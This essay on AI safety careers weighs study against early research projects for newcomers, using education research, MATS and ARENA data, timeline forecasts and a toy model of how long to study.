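The psychologist Gary Klein doubts that insight needs preparation. Farnam Street quotes his criticism of Graham Wallas, whose 1926 model of creative thinking begins with a preparation stage. Klein collected many cases of people who had an insight without first struggling with the problem. He also pointed out that Wallas looked only at successes and ignored people who prepared hard and failed, a gap that also weakens Hamming's evidence.

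### Problems first or instruction first

Education researchers have compared attempting a problem before and after learning how to solve it. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) uses the example of standard deviation. A teacher usually explains the concept and the formula, then sets problems. In the reverse order, students first try to invent their own measure of how much some data vary. They normally fail, and the teacher then builds on their attempts to explain standard deviation.

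*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried problems before instruction did better than those who had instruction first, by about 0.36 standard deviations. That would put the average student who tried problems first ahead of about 64% of the other group. Kapur is a leading advocate of the method, but the advantage is fairly large for a change in the order of teaching.

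The benefit of trying problems before instruction depends on the student's age and on what they are learning. Second and fifth graders did not get the same benefit as older students. Sinha told Tech & Learning that instruction first works just as well for learning to carry out a procedure, such as calculating a standard deviation. Trying problems first helps more when students need to understand why the procedure works or apply it to something new, which is closer to what researchers do.

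Self-selection could explain much of the apparent benefit of attempting problems early in one university example, because keen students are more likely to volunteer for extra work. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a news release from ETH Zurich, describes a course that only about 55% of students had historically passed. About 60% of the class chose to do extra problems before the lectures, and their success rate was "20 percent higher". Suppose that means 75%. If the problems had no effect and the overall pass rate stayed at 55%, 25% of the other students would have passed.

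Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark made the best-known case for the other side in 2006. They argued that novices learn poorly with little guidance because searching for a solution takes up the limited working memory they need for learning. This conflicts less with Sinha and Kapur's result than it may seem, since the students who tried problems first were also taught afterwards. The studies compare whether practice or teaching should come first, so they don't support leaving a beginner alone with a problem.

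A research project usually has no teacher who knows the answer, so the classroom results only partly apply. They apply best to replicating a paper, where a newcomer can attempt the result and then see how the original researchers got it. Ngo recommends replication at this stage. A mentor can also provide some of the missing instruction, and Ngo says finding the best possible mentor should be the main priority for anyone with little research experience.

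The classroom studies are also about teaching particular concepts, while a newcomer must choose between months of courses and months of projects. The studies are better evidence for trying a problem before reading each chapter than for skipping the textbook.

### Replies to the case for starting early

Akash and Larsen warn that people can overcorrect for each of their traps, for example by never learning the relevant mathematics. Chan gives the same warning about his own collection, and adds that he wrote most of the posts in about three hours and that readers shouldn't take them too seriously.

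A commenter on the seven traps made a more basic objection. Many researchers who have made important contributions to alignment have doctorates, and the field is nowhere near solving the problem, so nobody knows whether being able to engage with existing research is the right preparation. The commenter feared the advice would produce people who resemble today's successful researchers but struggle to think beyond their work, and said that useful innovations in new fields have come from people with a wide and deep education. This is a fair criticism of the six-to-twelve-month estimate, though the same uncertainty applies to every other plan, including a doctorate.

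Another commenter replied that there may not be time for long study. If advanced AI is two or three years away, two years of preparation would use up most or all of that time. With three years left, two years of study would have to triple the value of the remaining year's research to break even. With ten years left, it would have to raise the value of each remaining year by only 25%. People who disagree about how long to study may disagree because they expect advanced AI to arrive at different times.

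Ngo makes an exception for alignment theory, which seems to him to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical judgement. He doubts that any current theoretical approach will work, but thinks even partial success could be very valuable. He also lists Wentworth's work on natural abstractions among the directions that newcomers overrate. Much of his disagreement with Wentworth is therefore about which research is worth doing, and someone who agreed with Wentworth on that would have less reason to follow Ngo's advice on preparation.

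Chan reviewed his advice in December 2024 and thought it had held up, but he no longer actively recommended the post. Others had since published similar advice, and alignment researchers had moved strongly towards empirical work in the previous two years. He attributed much of that shift to the pace of AI progress, which had turned many of the conceptual projects of 2022 into questions people could test experimentally.

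## When each kind of advice fits

Advisers disagree about how long to study in large part because their readers want to do different work. Wentworth writes for future theorists, while Nanda and Mukobi write mainly for people who will run experiments. Advisers also tend to recommend the path they took themselves, as Wentworth warned. He spent years studying the material on his own list, and Nanda has no doctorate.

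### Theoretical and empirical work

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career review that describes the field as of about 2023, gives different entry requirements for the two kinds of work. Its advice on the basics treats mathematics as much less important than programming and practical machine learning. It repeats a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. An applicant passes this test by finishing a project, and 300 hours of work takes less than two months at 40 hours a week.

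Theorists spend much of their time proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks. According to the review, the sign of a good fit is that someone could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for it as an undergraduate. The Alignment Research Center, one of the few organisations then hiring junior theorists, was open to people with no research background, but it looked for broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, practice at things like proving theorems, and a lot of prior thought about alignment. Most people would need years of study to meet that standard, which gives Wentworth some support from outside his circle.

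Even so, a future theorist doesn't have to wait years before trying anything. 80,000 Hours suggests reading about one topic for 10 to 100 hours, then spending about as long trying to come up with new ideas on it. It also mentions a slower route of leading empirical research first and moving into theory later. Theory has fewer jobs, so studying for it is riskier.

A doctorate is hard to classify as either preparation or learning by doing. It looks like preparation because it takes four to six years and the vast majority of research leads have one. But 80,000 Hours thinks its main benefit is practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda, which is learning by doing over a long period.

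Empirical work also varies in the skills mentors look for. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced research mentors, analysed how it selected its summer 2026 cohort. One part of that unsigned analysis, *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (MATS, 2026), compared the applicants whom different groups of mentors chose to rank. Interpretability mentors put most weight on mathematics and research skill. Mentors working on oversight and control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned, favoured software engineering and soft skills.

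Ngo thinks first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin deep learning research. The interpretability result is compatible with his view, because it shows which applicants mentors wanted, and mentors may treat mathematical skill as a sign of general ability. Still, an applicant who hopes to work on interpretability has more reason to study mathematics than one who hopes to work on control.

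### A model of the time left

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the value of study depends on the time left.

Suppose a newcomer who starts research today produces 1 unit of output a year. Each year of study raises that yearly rate by b = 0.5. A year of research also teaches, but only half as much (k = 0.5), so it raises the rate by 0.25. Someone who has T years and studies for the first s of them produces a total of

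(1 + bs)(T − s) + kb(T − s)²/2.

The first term is the rate they reach by the end of their study, multiplied by the years remaining. The second is the extra output from what they learn while doing research.

The first stretch of study loses output at a rate of 1 unit a year, but it raises the later rate by b(1 − k), or 0.25, more than the same time spent on research would have. It therefore takes four years to make up this loss. In general, some study increases total output only if T is greater than 1/(b(1 − k)). For longer T, the best length of study is ((1 − k)T − 1/b)/(2 − k).

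| Years left | Best length of study | Output with the best length | Output with no study first | Output with two years of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | None | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2 years | 24 | 22.5 | 24 |
| 20 | 5.3 years | 81 | 70 | 76.5 |

If someone studies for two years because they expect to have ten, but turns out to have only three, they produce about half of what they could have. They lose only about 6% if they expect three years, start at once, and turn out to have ten. With these numbers, a person who is unsure how long they have should lean towards starting early.

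The result also depends heavily on k. If people learn as fast from research as from study (k = 1), studying first is never worthwhile, because a year of research raises the rate as much as a year of study and also produces something. At k = 0.75 the break-even point is eight years, and at k = 0.25 it is under three. A good mentor probably raises k, and so does quick feedback, which is one reason to expect k to be higher in empirical work than in theory.

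Wentworth could fairly object to the starting value. He thinks most people who begin without the right background make no progress on the problems that matter, so their output should start at zero. The best length of study is then a third of the time left, however short (16 months if four years are left). If their failed attempts also teach them nothing, the best length rises to half the time left. So two people who agree on how much time is left can still give opposite advice.

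The model leaves out a good deal. It treats study and research as alternatives, though many people do both in the same week. Skill grows in a straight line in the model, and a unit of output has the same value whenever it arrives. If alignment results are worth more before companies build very powerful systems than afterwards, that is another reason to start early.

### Forecasts of the time left

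Forecasters disagree about AI timelines enough to change which advice fits. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

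Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

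If a newcomer's research stops mattering in 2030, they have three or four years, and the best choice in the model is to start research without studying first. If it stops mattering in 2040, they have about 13 years, and the best choice is to study for three years, which would raise their total output by about 10%. But someone who planned around Erdil's median and studied for three years would have produced nothing by 2029, and Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of an explosion before then.

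These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, which may not tell a newcomer how long their own work will be useful. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though jobs will change radically. On that view, human research could matter well after the dates that Patel and Erdil give. By contrast, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. A successful pause would give newcomers more time and make study more worthwhile, so the right amount of preparation depends partly on politics.

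80,000 Hours argues that whether to do a doctorate should not depend much on such forecasts, mainly because students can do useful research during the degree. It also thinks that how well a particular doctorate suits someone probably matters more than any delay it causes, and that students can drop out if they learn that time is short.

Those are good arguments, but they come from a review that called transformative AI by the end of the 2030s "plausible". A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2027 would finish two years after Patel's date. Being able to leave early matters more now than when the review was written, and so does choosing a topic that yields alignment results in the first two years.

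### What employers look for

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people AI safety organisations need. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions from the interviews, so it doesn't measure what makes researchers succeed. Interviewees also described fellowships as crucial for hiring, a finding in which MATS has a stake because it runs a fellowship.

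The interviewees complained mainly about a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of their supervision drops, so organisations wait for candidates who need little of it. The best evidence that someone is ready is having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. Employers trust this more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

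That favours early projects with other people over long private study, at least as a way to get hired. A student who spends two years alone with textbooks may learn a great deal, but nobody in the field will be able to vouch for their research. The same shortage weakens Ngo's advice to start early with the best possible mentor. MATS accepts only about 4–7% of applicants, so most newcomers will not get a mentor through it. Someone without a mentor learns more slowly from research, which lowers k in the model and strengthens the case for structured study.

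A short project with a mentor may not settle much either. Some interviewees said three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used only for hiring, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates.

The interviewees thought research taste was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. At the time, organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, whom MATS calls "Iterators". Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years.

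A reader who asked how well the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report had held up was told that nobody had formally checked, but that they seemed to have been right in direction. A newcomer should therefore be cautious about planning several years of training around the 2025 predictions.

### What AI agents change

AI agents have already changed how leading companies work. Some teams at these companies told MATS Research that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build entire software features on their own.

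METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months embedded at Anthropic and published its conclusions in November 2026. Patel cites them as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding up AI progress, and Mowshowitz reports that many people reconsidered their forecasts in response.

Erdil is less sure that such a speed-up would keep reinforcing itself. In the discussion Patel hosted, Erdil said the evidence was too weak to be confident that better AIs would keep getting more out of the same computing power, enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. They disagree about research at the leading AI companies, and a beginner's first alignment project may go quite differently.

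AI makes it much easier for that beginner to start. An agent can write the code for a small experiment, explain an unfamiliar method and find a bug that would once have taken a weekend to track down. The Timaeus researcher made an exception for people who can't program, saying they should learn that first. That exception is less compelling than it was in 2025.

But the beginner also has to judge what the agent produces. The people MATS Research interviewed said senior engineers get far more out of these tools than juniors do. Seniors notice and correct poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite the whole thing. The problem is worse in research, because an experiment can run without errors and still fail to test the hypothesis.

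In the model, the best length of study depends on the ratio of starting output to the yearly gain from study. If AI doubles what an untrained beginner can produce and changes nothing else, the best length with ten years left falls from two years to eight months. If AI also doubles the gain from study, because trained people can direct it better, the best length returns to two years. The interviews suggest that training does multiply the benefit of AI, but we can't estimate by how much from 23 conversations.

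It is also unclear how newcomers will acquire this judgement. Today's senior engineers built it over years of writing and fixing code. A student who has an agent write the code from the first week will see many more finished experiments, which may build research taste faster, but will get less practice finding out why something broke. A sensible compromise is to build a few things by hand, as Nanda's month of basics requires, then use agents freely and check their results closely.

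Research taste may not stay a human speciality either. Some applicants to MATS in 2026 took a written test in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the 24 people flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2, while the 55 applicants in the top category averaged 64.4. Scoring well on a written test is very different from choosing a good problem and working on it for a year, but the result should worry anyone who plans to rely on taste as the thing AI can't supply.

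Something similar applies to Wentworth's case for broad mathematical knowledge. He wants researchers to recognise when a problem resembles something from another field, and an AI system has read about all of those fields. By late 2026 AI had also proved a run of long-open mathematical conjectures, the "avalanche" in Patel's title. A theorist who has stated a problem precisely can now get much more help with the proof, but they still need enough mathematics to state the problem and to see whether the theorem applies to real AI systems.

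### Whether study or projects predict later research

MATS has the most detailed data on what newcomers did before and after joining, and its analysis partly tested which kind of preparation works. *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that, in the two cohorts with the relevant scores, an applicant's earlier publication record was the strongest single predictor of whether they published after the program.

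This is the closest thing to evidence for early projects, but it is weak. Only 23 of the 108 fellows in the two cohorts had published since, and the later cohort had only had about six months in which to publish. The analysis also tested its predictions on the same people it had used to make them, which makes the results look better than they are. Most importantly, a publication record doesn't show how someone got it. Both a person who skipped courses and started experimenting at 19 and a doctoral student with seven years of university could have one.

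Mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme are harder to predict. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. No single item, including level of education, was a strong predictor in all three. Much of the remaining variation may come from the project or from how well the fellow and mentor get on.

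A coding test was a particularly poor predictor of mentors' later ratings. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that scores in three cohorts predicted admission fairly well but had almost no correlation with those ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). Most applicants with low scores weren't admitted, so the comparison covers a narrow range of scores and can't show that coding skill is useless. But it suggests that more practice for the test is a poor use of time once someone codes well enough to be admitted.

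Collecting programmes seems to do little to help applicants get selected. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, each applicant listed. If you picked one applicant whom mentors had ranked and one whom they hadn't, the count would put the ranked applicant ahead about 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The count treats a weekend course and a serious research programme alike, so the result is better evidence against padding an application than against studying.

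Former fellows report learning from supervised research. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with increasing their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 24 with giving them professional connections. The survey was voluntary and attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni.

The best recent data on a taught course come from ARENA, a five-week programme in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety. ARENA surveyed the 26 people who completed its May–June 2026 course. Their average self-rating rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 in mechanistic interpretability and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models. They estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, which fits Wentworth's observation that self-study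 mostly fails when people lose motivation.

ARENA's participants were hardly beginners, since twelve had or were pursuing doctorates and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. The six who had full-time jobs in the field lined up by the end had all received their offers before the course started. The survey ended on the last day of the course, so it can't show whether the course led to better research.

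A larger dataset covers more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists the relationship between academic background and later path as a question the dataset could still be used to answer. The answer still wouldn't settle whether a newcomer should study for a long time first or start early, because people who choose long study differ from people who start early in ability, money and the kind of research they want to do.
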